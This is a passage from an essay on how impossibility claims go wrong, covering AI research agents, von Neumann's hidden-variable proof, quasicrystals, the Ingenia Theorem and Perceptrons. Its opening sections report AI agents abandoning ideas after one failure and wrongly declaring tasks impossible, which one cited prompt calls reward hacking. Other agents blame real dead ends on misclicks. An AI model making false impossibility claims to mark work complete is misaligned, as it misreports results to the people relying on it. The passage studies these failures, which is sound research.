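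The evidence is limited to two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The models are no longer the newest. In their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers call the findings tentative and report that they disagree on the explanation. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think the agents settled on an early conclusion and could not use criticism. I think the second explanation fits the TabPFN run better, if only because the criticism was there in the reviews.

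*Agon* (2026), a paper on another research system, calls this habit "premature abandonment": the system decides after one negative experiment that an idea is infeasible, and stops. The decision can also spread through the agent that coordinates the work. After several workers had given up on a task, this agent began to treat further work on it as futile. If each worker stopped after much the same first try, the coordinator was counting one failure several times. The builders are describing their own system and didn't measure the problem, so their account can't show how common it is.

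### Dead ends mistaken for missed clicks

Agents also make the opposite error of carrying on when success is impossible, and in some settings this is far more common. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave agents planning problems, some of which had no solution. The agents recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable problems. They wrongly claimed that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable problems. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) likewise found that agents often kept working after researchers removed a tool the agents needed.

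These results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to give up. The difference probably comes from what counts as finishing the task. An agent with a planning problem has to produce a plan, so it produces one whether or not it is valid, while an agent with a research question can finish by reporting a negative answer.

In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how agents interpret failure, testing them on computer puzzles played by looking at the screen and clicking. In one game, Bolt Unscrew, the player frees wooden boards by moving the screws that hold them into empty holes. A screw that moves without freeing a board uses up a hole, and once no hole is free, the level is lost. The game rejects every further move but displays no message that the level is lost.

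The researchers restored 24 lost positions and let GPT-5.6 Sol continue playing from each. In two thirds of the runs, the agent blamed the rejected moves on execution errors, such as a misplaced click, and tried other targets. Only 8 of the 24 runs recovered. When the researchers told the agent that the board needed recovery, 23 did. The agent never restarted a board that was still solvable, so the hint did not simply make it quicker to give up.

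Even when a hint helped the agent recover the board, its plan still failed. It completed the level in none of the 45 runs that recovered, and in 34 it built another dead end, typically within about two minutes. In a further test, the agent replayed levels it had lost, with its memory of the attempt erased, kept in full or replaced by its own summary. No retry succeeded, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end. Erasing the memory, which some systems do to get past plateaus, made no difference here. The summaries help explain why keeping the memory was no better. In all 24, the agent blamed execution or missing information and did not mention that the holes had run out. In 15, it instructed itself to resume the failed attempt.

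A count of such retries can be misleading, as one level shows. A human player and GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that could also write code, both began by filling the four free holes and getting stuck. The human changed the opening moves and finished the level on the third attempt. Astra repeated the same dead end five times, then finished on its eighth attempt. Someone who stopped the run after five failures would have had little more evidence than after the first. This comparison rests on a single human player, who also reached dead ends in 52 of 69 attempts at levels of this game.

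In the puzzles, the agent ran into a real limit and blamed its own clicking. The TabPFN agent made the opposite mistake, blaming the problem for failures that came from the limits of its own tests. Both agents recorded their failures accurately but misidentified the cause. Telling agents to be more persistent would therefore correct the second error but could make the first worse, and telling them to be more willing to stop would have the opposite effect.

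### Making agents stay with an idea

The Station is a simulated research community whose agents also work on mathematics. For *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, its designers added two mechanisms meant to stop agents from changing direction too early.

One is the Supervisor, an agent that can't run experiments or publish papers. After a short initial period, every other agent must send it a research proposal and commit to that direction for at least 60 ticks. A tick is one round in which each agent receives an update and responds, and a run lasts 300 ticks. The Supervisor checks on progress and rejects nearly all requests to switch directions. If an agent reports bugs or negative results, the Supervisor tells it to dig deeper or try another version of the same idea.

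The other mechanism, Meta Reflection, interrupts each agent every 50 ticks and has it review its own work as an outside expert would. GPT-5.5 writes the review, even if the agent normally runs on another model, and a randomly chosen prompt sets the topic. One prompt has the agent check whether it dismissed a whole class of methods because of a single run. Under another, claiming impossibility on flawed grounds in order to call the work complete counts as a form of reward hacking, which means getting credit without achieving the task's purpose.

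The researchers tested the two mechanisms on a question from a published paper, whether a neural network that plays a box-pushing game forms internal plans. They hid the paper from the agents, divided its main findings into eleven parts and counted how many the agents rediscovered. With both mechanisms, the agents recovered 75.8% on average over three runs. Without either, they recovered 57.9%, or about two fewer of the eleven. The largest drop was in experiments that altered the network's internal plans to see whether its behaviour changed. An agent can run these experiments only after it has found the plans, so it helps to stay with a line of work.

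The average project also became shorter without the mechanisms, falling from 67.0 ticks to 55.5. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Supervisor lengthens projects by forbidding most early changes. The full system had recovered 72.4% of the findings by tick 100, and the remaining 200 ticks added only about three percentage points. Any contribution the mechanisms made on this task therefore seems to have come mostly in the first 100 ticks.

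The experiment only loosely supports the idea that agents left to themselves abandon useful work too soon. It covers one task, with three runs per condition. The researchers removed both mechanisms together, so the gain might come from the enforced commitment, the reviews, or the two combined. Meta Reflection also does more than encourage persistence. In one case it prompted an agent to stop studying how the network tracked walls and to study movable boxes, which were more relevant to planning. An agent may also change direction just because it found something easier to do, without having declared the old direction hopeless.

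Every run also had something to find, since the researchers had taken the question from a paper with known results. That makes persistence look low-risk. A 60-tick commitment to a real dead end would use up a fifth of an agent's run, and this experiment could not measure how often that would happen in research where nobody knows the answer.

These runs also can't show how often agents make false impossibility claims without a warning, because every Meta Reflection includes the instruction to "never make a global impossibility claim". Taken literally, that instruction would also forbid correct claims, such as the TabPFN agent's point that an alarm can't detect changed answers from unchanged inputs.

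## How an impossibility argument can assume its own conclusion

A proof of impossibility covers only methods that fit its assumptions, and one of those assumptions may already exclude the thing in question. The argument is then circular because it assumes, openly or in a definition, what it is meant to prove. Every step can be valid, so checking the steps won't expose the fault. The best-known possible example is a proof about quantum mechanics that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1932. Physicists cited it for decades as proof that a whole kind of theory was impossible, although a philosopher had objected to it in print by 1935 and a theory of that kind appeared in 1952.

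### Von Neumann's proof

Quantum mechanics usually predicts probabilities. If physicists prepare a thousand particles in exactly the same way and measure the same property of each, they generally get a mixture of results. Perhaps the particles only seemed identical, and each had some further property that fixed its result in advance. Physicists call such a property a hidden variable. The idea had already worked for gases, whose apparently random behaviour comes from the positions and speeds of molecules that nobody can follow one by one.

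If hidden variables exist, one could in principle sort the thousand particles into groups whose members all give the same result, whatever the measurement. Von Neumann called such groups dispersion-free, because their results don't spread out. He made four general assumptions and proved that no dispersion-free group can satisfy all of them. In the summary that Mermin and Schack give in *Homer nodded* (2018), they are roughly these:

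- Every physical quantity has an average value in any group of systems.
- Averages add up. The average of R + S is the average of R plus the average of S, even if no experiment can measure R and S together.
- Each quantity corresponds to a mathematical object called a Hermitian operator, and a function of the quantity corresponds to the same function of the operator.
- The sum of two quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators.

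From these assumptions von Neumann derived a formula for every average,

Exp(R) = Tr(UR),

where U is an operator that describes the group and Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

*Hidden Variables* (Golub and Lamoreaux, 2024) goes through the rest of the argument, which is shortest for spin. Spin is a property of particles such as electrons, and measuring it along any direction gives either +1 or −1. The question is whether the spin along a given direction is +1, with yes scored as 1 and no as 0. In a dispersion-free group the answer is the same for every particle, so the average score is exactly 0 or 1. According to the formula, the average changes smoothly as the direction turns, and since it can't jump between 0 and 1, it can't change at all. But half a turn reverses the direction, which must turn every yes into a no. This contradiction means that no dispersion-free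 group exists.

### Where additivity fails

The problem is the second assumption, additivity. Measuring spin along x gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring it along y. Quantum mechanics also treats the sum of the two spins as a separate measurable quantity. An experimenter measures it by taking the spin along the diagonal between x and y and multiplying by √2, so the result is always +√2 or −√2, about ±1.41. In a dispersion-free group, each quantity has a single value, which is also its average. Additivity then requires two values of ±1 to add up to ±√2, but their sum can only be −2, 0 or 2.

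So hidden variables and additivity can't both hold for individual particles. Additivity does hold for the averages in every quantum state, and von Neumann also required it for each group of particles with the same hidden-variable values. *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (Mermin, 1993) calls this assumption "silly", because a relation can hold on average without holding in each case.

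The physicist John Bell made the same point with a working model in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966). Each particle has a hidden number λ, spread evenly between −½ and ½. Suppose every particle gives +1 when measured along x. For a measurement at an angle θ of up to 90° to x, Bell's rule gives the positive result when λ is greater than −½ cos θ and the negative result otherwise. The threshold is −½ along x, 0 along y and about −0.354 along the diagonal between them.

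| Hidden number λ | Share of particles | Spin along x | Spin along y | The two values added | Measured sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 50% | +1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| −0.354 to 0 | 35.4% | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1.41 |
| −0.5 to −0.354 | 14.6% | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Average | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns differ in every row but have the same average. All the averages match quantum mechanics, and λ fixes every result in advance. Bell wanted only to show that von Neumann's argument had not excluded such a scheme, and he attached no physical meaning to λ.

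He also explained why the values needn't add up. Measuring spin along x takes a magnet in one orientation, measuring it along y takes another, and measuring the sum takes a third. The third result comes from a separate measurement, so there is no reason for it to equal the sum of the first two.

### Hermann's objection

Grete Hermann, a philosopher and mathematician, had found the same gap more than thirty years before Bell. She belonged to a school of philosophy that held causality to be necessary for any science. In 1933 she wrote a manuscript against von Neumann's proof and sent it to several leading physicists. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, reports that Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg took it seriously. Their colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker answered for Bohr. He conceded at once that the mathematics alone couldn't rule out a deterministic extension of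 quantum mechanics, but thought there were strong physical reasons against one.

Her published version of 1935 has a short section called "The circle in von Neumann's proof". She accepted that averages add up in any group of particles that a quantum state fully describes. But if someone picked out some of those particles by a newly discovered feature, additivity would carry over to the smaller group only if the feature made no difference to the results. She concluded that "the proof runs in a circle", because it was meant to settle whether a feature that does make a difference could exist.

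Her objection had little effect. *Challenging the gospel* (Seevinck 2016) says the proof soon acquired a "cult" status, and Mermin writes that physicists seem to have ignored Hermann entirely. Dieks's explanation is that few physicists read the philosophical series in which Hermann's essay appeared, and her four-page summary in a well-known science journal didn't mention von Neumann. By then Heisenberg had also persuaded her that physics did not need hidden variables, and she advised against searching for them.

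*Grete Hermann's ethical philosophy of physics* (Reichenberger, 2024) describes a 1968 letter to Hermann in which the historian Max Jammer pointed out that a proof with an unnecessarily narrow assumption isn't the same as a circular proof. Hermann replied that he might be right and that she was willing to drop the charge of circularity. She wrote that her main point had been that von Neumann drew his conclusion too hastily.

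Jammer's distinction is fair, but it makes little difference to how persuasive the proof should have been. The conclusion of any valid proof is already contained in its assumptions, so a proof should persuade someone who doubts the conclusion only if they have an independent reason to accept the assumptions. A physicist who suspected that hidden variables existed had no reason to think their values would add up in this way, so the proof gave that physicist no reason to reconsider.

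### Bohm's theory and the long reception

In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published a theory with hidden variables that reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics. In this theory a particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. Louis de Broglie had proposed the essential idea in 1927, so an outline of the counterexample existed before the proof.

Bohm's treatment of a particle trapped between two walls shows how his theory avoids von Neumann's conclusion. If the particle is in a state of definite energy, it is at rest. When an experimenter removes the walls to measure its momentum, the wave changes and pushes the particle left or right, so the experimenter records a momentum that the particle didn't have before. The recorded values therefore depend on the apparatus as well as the particle, and they need not add up as von Neumann required. Bohm wrote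 that the proof had covered only "an excessively narrow class of hidden parameters".

Bell had first learned of the proof from a 1949 book by the Nobel laureate Max Born, in a passage that *Bell and von Neumann* (Bernstein, 2011) reprints. Born accepted that determinism might one day return, but wrote that von Neumann had started from a few very plausible postulates and shown that "no concealed parameters can be introduced" to make quantum mechanics deterministic. Bell couldn't check this because von Neumann's book existed only in German. When Bohm's papers came out, Bell concluded that something had to be wrong with the proof, and a German-speaking colleague, Franz Mandl, told him what it said.

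Eleven years after Bohm's working counterexample, Jauch and Piron presented a theorem in *Can Hidden Variables be Excluded in Quantum Mechanics?* (1963) that they described as a strengthening of von Neumann's. It replaced additivity with a rule borrowed from logic, that if two statements about a system are each certain to be true, it is also certain that both are true. The two statements could concern spin along different directions, which no single experiment can test together, so the rule is less harmless than it sounds. Bell objected to the theorem on the same grounds as before. Freire reports in *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* that Bell recalled Jauch's effort as "like a red light to a bull".

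Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker also questioned the additivity assumption when they read the proof in 1961, as *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014) notes. Bell's analysis sat in a drawer at the journal's offices for over a year before it appeared in 1966. In *Impossible Pilot Wave* (1982), he asked why people had kept producing impossibility proofs after Bohm, some as late as 1978.

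Some of the later proofs, including two of Bell's, did establish real limits. One assumes additivity only for quantities that an experimenter can measure together. It rules out hidden variables for any system more complex than a single spin of the kind in the table, as long as the result of a measurement doesn't depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. The other, now known as Bell's theorem, rules out any hidden-variable theory in which distant particles can't influence each other. Neither proof rules out Bohm's theory, because its results depend on the whole apparatus and its particles influence each other at a distance.

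### How much did von Neumann claim?

Not everyone accepts that von Neumann made a mistake. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argues that Bell misread him, and Dieks extends the argument to Hermann. Von Neumann knew that nobody measures such a sum by adding two separate results, and he wrote that the sum has a meaning only "in an implicit way". On this reading, additivity can't be false because it defines R + S as the quantity whose average is the sum of the averages of R and S.

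In the table of Bell's model, the column that adds the two hidden values contains a quantity of the kind Bub describes. It is 2 or 0, while a measurement along the diagonal gives ±1.41. So the fourth rule, that the sum of the quantities corresponds to the sum of the operators, fails. Bub and Dieks conclude that von Neumann's proof is correct and useful because it shows that a theory with hidden variables can't connect quantities to operators in the way quantum mechanics does. Bohm's theory doesn't connect them that way.

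Von Neumann's words partly support them. He wrote that it would be "an exaggeration" to say that his result had eliminated causality, and he granted that quantum mechanics might be false. But in the same passage he wrote that there was at present "no reason and no excuse" to go on talking about causality in nature. Golub and Lamoreaux add that the English edition has him promising to "prove" whether hidden variables are possible, while the German verb, *prüfen*, means to examine or test. The English wording might have misled English readers, but Hermann probably read the original.

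Mermin and Schack reply that the fourth assumption already defines the sum, through the operators. Additivity is then a separate claim about averages, and it can fail inside the hidden groups without changing any prediction of quantum mechanics. Von Neumann considered giving up only the two assumptions about operators, which would explain why he thought hidden variables would require quantum mechanics to be "objectively false". Mermin and Schack are more convincing on this point, because he never explained why he couldn't give up additivity instead.

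The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since both accept that a theory with hidden variables has to break at least one of the four assumptions, and that Bohm's theory exists and does so. The theorem's defenders give it a more modest conclusion, so their defence can't also cover readers who cited it as a general ban on such theories. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) describes the same pattern in another of von Neumann's arguments, about whether a formal system can prove its own consistency. It too objects to the assumptions but accepts the deduction.

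### Crystals with a forbidden symmetry

A definition can make an argument circular even when nobody disputes the theorem behind it. For most of the twentieth century, textbooks defined a crystal as a solid whose atoms form a pattern that repeats at regular intervals in every direction. The points at which the pattern repeats form a lattice. A lattice in two or three dimensions can look the same after a half, third, quarter or sixth of a turn, but a theorem rules out a fifth of a turn.

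The proof is short. In the plane, every lattice point is a whole-number combination of two basic steps. A rotation that maps the lattice onto itself must carry each step to another whole-number combination, so the matrix that describes the rotation contains only whole numbers, and its trace is a whole number too. The trace doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. In ordinary perpendicular coordinates, the matrix for a rotation by an angle θ has cos θ twice on its diagonal, so

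2 cos θ must be a whole number.

Since it lies between −2 and 2, few angles are left.

| Symmetry | Angle θ | 2 cos θ | Possible in a lattice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 180° | −2 | Yes |
| 3-fold | 120° | −1 | Yes |
| 4-fold | 90° | 0 | Yes |
| 5-fold | 72° | 0.618… | No |
| 6-fold | 60° | 1 | Yes |
| 10-fold | 36° | 1.618… | No |

In three dimensions the trace is 1 + 2 cos θ, which gives the same list.

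In April 1982 the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman was studying a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese with an electron microscope. When electrons pass through a solid, they form a diffraction pattern, and sharp spots in the pattern mean that the atoms are highly ordered. Shechtman's alloy gave sharp spots arranged in rings of ten. Scientists recognised crystals by their sharp spots, but by the textbook definition this alloy could not be a crystal.

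Some concluded that the pattern had to come from something else. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, argued that Shechtman had seen several ordinary crystals grown together at angles, which can imitate a forbidden symmetry. This was a reasonable alternative, because such "twins" are common and researchers could test for them. The definition of a crystal as periodic was, by itself, a much worse reason to doubt the result. The theorem shows that no periodic solid has fivefold symmetry, but it doesn't cover the broader claim about nature that no solid gives sharp spots with fivefold symmetry. The argument seemed to prove the broader claim only because "crystal" was used both for periodic solids and for any solid that gives sharp spots.

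Roger Penrose's tilings of the plane, found in the 1970s, had already shown that a pattern can be orderly and have fivefold symmetry without repeating at regular intervals. Shechtman and three colleagues published the alloy's diffraction pattern in 1984, and other researchers soon named such materials quasicrystals. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal to any solid with an essentially discrete diffraction pattern, meaning one made of distinct spots. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

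The theorem is still true, but the trace calculation also shows a way around it. In four dimensions, a rotation can turn two planes at once, one by 72° and the other by 144°. The trace is then 2 cos 72° + 2 cos 144°, or 0.618 − 1.618, which is exactly −1. So a lattice in four dimensions can have fivefold symmetry, and projecting a suitable slice of one onto a plane gives an ordered but non-periodic pattern like Penrose's.

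### Searches and checks that allow only one answer

An automated search also relies on assumptions, but many of them are in the code, where a reader of the final report won't see them. The choice of starting point or coordinates, or of what counts as a valid result, can exclude a better solution before the search begins. Citing the search as evidence that no better solution exists is then circular.

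The agent that ruled out a TabPFN detector after testing six signals came close to assuming its own conclusion. The conclusion follows only if those six signals are representative of all the others, which is what the agent needed to show. The quantum-circuit search that accepted only one basis and the 35,000 restarts around a known solution had the same kind of restriction, but nobody cited either as proof of a limit.

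A constructed example shows how convincing such a search can look. An agent wants to find the largest number of coins that can touch a central coin of the same size without overlapping, which is six. Its program allows coins only at multiples of 45° around the centre, which gives eight positions, and tests all 256 combinations. The largest valid one has four coins. The agent suspects that the grid is too coarse, so it halves the spacing, and the maximum it finds rises to five. It keeps halving the spacing, but the maximum stays at five.

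Six coins fit only with gaps of exactly 60°, and halving 45° any number of times never produces a grid that contains such a gap. The searches therefore miss the six-coin arrangement, even though the code has no bugs, each search is exhaustive, and the result seems to have settled at five. A second program that reads its positions from the same grid would also return five, but this would add no evidence. A better check would be to enter the six-coin arrangement by hand. The program couldn't represent it, and the agent would see that its searches could never have found it.

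A scoring program can also have the outcome built in. In the sorting-network run, the reversed score would have hidden any network that beat the record. The auditing agent tested the program with invalid networks, which could show only whether it accepted bad solutions, not whether it scored good ones correctly. Adding a useless comparison to the end of the record network would have exposed the error, because the network would have been longer but still valid, and its score would have risen.

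### Which assumption would a success have to break?

These cases suggest a test for any claim that something is impossible. The first step is to list the assumptions, including the definitions and any restrictions in the code. The next is to ask which of them a success would have to break. The limit is real if that assumption is part of the problem, but the question is still open if the argument or the search added it.

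| Claim | What a success would have to break | Where the assumption comes from |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden variables can underlie quantum mechanics | The rule that values add up as averages do, or the link between sums and operators | The proof |
| No solid gives sharp spots with fivefold symmetry | The rule that ordered atoms repeat at regular intervals | The old definition of a crystal |
| No signal inside TabPFN can warn of a drop in accuracy | The restriction to six signals | The agent's choice of experiments |
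| An alarm that receives only the inputs can't detect a change that affects only the answers | The restriction to inputs | The task |
| The ratio in the second autocorrelation inequality can't exceed 1 | The rule that the function is never negative | The problem |

The last two limits are genuine, and the only way past them is to change the problem.

Finding an assumption that a success could break shows where to look for a counterexample, but it doesn't show that the impossibility claim is false. Hermann identified the right assumption in 1935, but it took Bohm's theory to show that someone could build a theory without it.

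It also depends on having a complete list, which is the hard part. Bell's first theorem covers only quantities that an experimenter can measure together, so it seems to avoid his own objection to von Neumann. But he found that it had the same problem, because it relied on the unstated assumption that a measurement gives the same value whatever else the experimenter measures alongside it. He wrote that the danger was "not in the explicit but in the implicit assumptions".

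Bell and Hermann used different methods to find a proof's unstated assumption. Bell built the smallest example he could of the supposedly impossible thing, with one particle and one hidden number, and looked for the point where the proof no longer applied to it. Hermann, who had no example, checked whether each step of the proof would still hold if hidden variables existed, and found that the step about additivity would not.

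## How a name and repeated citation give a claim authority

Physicists could cite von Neumann's proof for decades without checking its assumptions. Most researchers likewise learn of an impossibility claim from a name or a reference in somebody else's paper. Relying on citations is usually sensible, since nobody has time to check every proof. But a sentence like "by the such-and-such theorem, this can't be done" leaves out the scope conditions, so a reader who knows the theorem only from that sentence can't pass them on. Each repetition also adds a citation, and a claim with a hundred citations looks better supported than a claim with one, even if all hundred lead back to the same argument.

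### The Ingenia Theorem

In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues announced a formal proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that creating AI with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so quickly with its size that no method can solve large cases in practice. They called the result the Ingenia Theorem, after an imaginary Dr. Ingenia who tries to build such an AI from data about human behaviour. Ingenia works under idealised conditions, so if the task is intractable for her, it should be at least as hard for real engineers.

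The theorem itself is one short sentence: "AI-by-Learning is intractable." AI-by-Learning is a precisely stated problem. The data are pairs, each made up of a situation s and a person's behaviour b in that situation, drawn at random from some distribution D. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a given length, that chooses a suitable behaviour in new situations noticeably more often than random guessing would:

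Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s contains the ones that suit situation s, and ε(n) is the required margin over chance. The margin may shrink as the situations get longer, but not too quickly. If every situation called for one of two answers, guessing would be right half the time, and a program that was right 51% of the time would meet the requirement. The theorem sounds very strong because this requirement is so low.

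The proof is a reduction. It shows that a fast learner would solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem researchers already believe to be intractable. The problem gives a source of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of bits and y is a single bit, and promises that either some short, fast program predicts y from x every time, or no short program does meaningfully better than a coin toss. The task is to work out which is true.

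Suppose a fast learner for AI-by-Learning exists. Given the pairs, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour, it returns a short program, which we can test on 10,000 new pairs. If no short program can beat a coin toss, it will get about 5,000 right, give or take a hundred. If a perfect program exists, the learner's program has to beat chance, and one that is right 55% of the time will get about 5,500. We can therefore tell from the score which promise was true, though we may need to repeat the test because the definition allows the learner to fail on some runs. A fast learner would thus give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, and since nobody expects one, there should be no fast learner either.

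The flaw is in what D stands for. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the main text introduces D as the distribution of human situations and behaviours. But in the reduction, D can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from, because the learner has to cope with whatever source of pairs it gets. The proof shows that every fast learner fails on some source of data, which computer scientists have known, at least roughly, since the 1980s. The answers in that data might come, for example, from a cryptographic hash function, a procedure designed to make its output look random. The proof does not show the headline claim that every fast learner fails on data about human behaviour.

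The gap is hard to close because nobody has a mathematical definition of "human-like" behaviour. Such behaviour clearly has a lot of structure (people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess), and structure can make a hard problem easy. Guerzhoy compares this with SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. SAT is believed to be intractable in general, but it is easy when each condition involves only two variables, so proving that a particular set of SAT problems is hard requires examining that set.

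van Rooij and colleagues treat it as significant that D must be a distribution that a fast program can sample from, which does exclude some sources. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction still lets in strings of gibberish that no person would ever produce. He also considers a possible repair. People can carry out algorithms by hand, perhaps including ones whose output nobody can learn to predict, so the data on human behaviour might contain an unlearnable part. But people need pen and paper for long calculations, and if the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. If somebody removes the steps, the task becomes artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key.

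The argument from Ingenia's ideal conditions fails for a similar reason. She has some advantages over real engineers, but the proof also requires her method to work on every source of data, while real engineers need theirs to work only on data about people. Her task is easier in some ways and harder in others, so its difficulty doesn't show that the real task is at least as hard.

Guerzhoy's rebuttal leaves the Ingenia Theorem unproven but does not show that it is false, since he does not claim to have shown that machine learning can produce human-like AI. The theorem is a good example of how a name can hide a scope condition. The phrase "AI-by-Learning" suggests a problem about AI, while the condition that the method must work "regardless of the distribution" is in the appendix. Guerzhoy suggests that the problem in the proof is really "the general problem of learning a tractable function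 from examples", and few people would have cited it as a result about human-level AI under that name.

It is harder to tell how much authority the name has given the claim. The paper has 24 citations in one database, but that count doesn't separate authors who rely on the theorem from those who criticise it or cite the paper for something else. Guerzhoy's rebuttal has since appeared in the same journal. In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), he credits van Rooij and colleagues for writing out a formal proof, because this let readers find the exact step that fails. Many arguments that AI can't do something are too vague to check this way.

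### Arguments that prove too much

Guerzhoy also gives a reason to distrust the proof that doesn't require finding the faulty step. Every line of the proof still works if one replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks have classified them well since 2012.

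Guerzhoy also gives the easier example of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is certainly learnable, and the proof would rule it out too. He adds this example because one could argue that ImageNet is intractable in theory even though networks manage it in practice.

An argument proves too much if the same steps would also prove something known to be false. The test is to find which facts about its subject the argument uses, then look for a different subject that shares those facts but for which the supposedly impossible thing is known to be possible. If every step still applies, at least one of them must be wrong. The Ingenia proof uses only one fact about human behaviour, that a fast program can sample it, so it was easy to find a substitute.

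Several of the earlier informal arguments fail this test. Kolmogorov's argument from how old long multiplication was would also have implied that 582 spheres was the maximum in dimension 11, since that record had stood for four decades. The TabPFN agent's inference from six failed signals, applied to AIDE after its first ten runs, would also have ruled out a medal.

The TabPFN agent's other argument, about an alarm that receives only the inputs, passes because it no longer works once the alarm also receives some of the answers. A good impossibility argument should stop working when someone applies it to a task that can be done.

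Guerzhoy's later paper applies a similar test to the broader claim that no feasible physical process can produce human-level language. But a physical process on Earth produced people, who have human-level language. Anyone who makes the claim has to suppose either that a standard assumption about hard problems is false, or that something exponentially unlikely happened here. The second is logically possible, so this objection is less decisive than the brightness example.

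An argument that fails the test is unsound, but its conclusion may still be true for some other reason. Passing the test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it could just mean that nobody has thought of the right substitute.

### Perceptrons

Readers can also come to trust a guess because it appears in the same book as a sound theorem. This happened with *Perceptrons*, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1969. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron was an early neural network that learned to recognise patterns in simple images. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) draws partly on interviews with the researchers involved to separate the book's proofs about these machines from its guesses.

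Each unit in such a network multiplies its incoming signals by adjustable weights, adds them up and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. A single unit of this kind can't compute "exclusive or", which means switching on when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are u and v and the threshold is t, the total with only one input on is u or v, so both must be greater than t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so t can't be negative. But with both inputs on, the total is u + v, which is greater than 2t and therefore greater than t, so the unit switches on when it should stay off, whatever the weights.

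Adding a hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. In Olazaran's example, the hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to the output unit, whose threshold is 0.5.

| Inputs | Direct signal | Signal from hidden unit | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| One on | 1 | 0 | 1 | On |
| Both on | 2 | −2 | 0 | Off |

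Minsky and Papert's theorems concerned larger machines with only one layer of adjustable weights. Fixed units each took input from a small part of the image, and an output unit combined their signals. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can't determine whether the number of black squares in an image is odd or even unless at least one fixed unit takes input from the whole image. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 had an image of 20 by 20 squares, and each fixed unit could take input from at most 40 of the 400. Minsky and Papert also proved that determining whether a shape is in one piece requires units that take input from more squares as the image grows, and from many hundreds in an image of 100 by 100.

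These results are correct for networks with one layer of adjustable weights and units with a limited view. Researchers already knew then that hidden units could get around some of the problems, but they had no reliable way to train networks that contained them. The book had no theorem that ruled out such a method. Minsky and Papert wrote that it was "our intuitive judgment" that extending the work to more layers would be "sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That may be too harsh, since Minsky and Papert had labelled it as intuition.

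Many readers ignored the label. Olazaran writes that people usually take the book as proof that perceptron research had too many problems to be worth pursuing. He thinks this reading became standard because supporters of symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols, had won the argument over the field's direction. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, largely agrees about the misreading but blames a habit of looking for one mechanism that explains all intelligence. He writes that this habit made it almost inevitable that the field would use the book "as proof that neural nets were universally bad", and adds that more than half of the book was about what perceptrons can do. He also admits that some hostility was behind the work, and that he and Minsky were partly driven by the view that misleading attempts to put neural networks to practical use were wasting money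 and effort.

Olazaran goes too far when he says there was nothing intrinsically compelling in the book's study of the perceptron's limitations. The short proof above is conclusive for a single unit, though readers could reasonably dispute whether results about one layer mattered for neural networks in general. His own history also shows that the book can't have ended the research by itself. Two of the leading groups, including one at SRI in California, had moved to other work by the mid-1960s, largely because they couldn't train networks with several layers.

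The authority of Minsky and Papert's book probably mattered more afterwards, by giving people a reason not to return to these networks. According to 37steps, a blog on pattern recognition, anyone who presented work on them for almost 25 years would face the question "didn't you read Minsky and Papert?" The question names the two researchers but not the theorem or its conditions, so it could stop a project on multilayer networks that the theorem didn't cover. This is a recollection, though, and nobody can say how many projects the question stopped.

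In the 1980s, researchers developed a practical method for training networks with several layers. Papert describes an experiment in which a small network with hidden units learned "exclusive or" after 2,232 rounds of training. He wasn't very impressed, since that is a lot of training for a task with four possible inputs. The result doesn't contradict the book's theorems, because the network had an extra layer. But it is evidence against the guess that more layers would be sterile, and today's language models, which have many layers, show that the guess was wrong.

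### A belief about a muscle disease

Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, measured how citation can turn a weakly supported claim into an accepted one. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), he studied a claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that damages the muscles. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 that addressed the claim. He then collected every statement they made about it, along with the citations they gave for those statements, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

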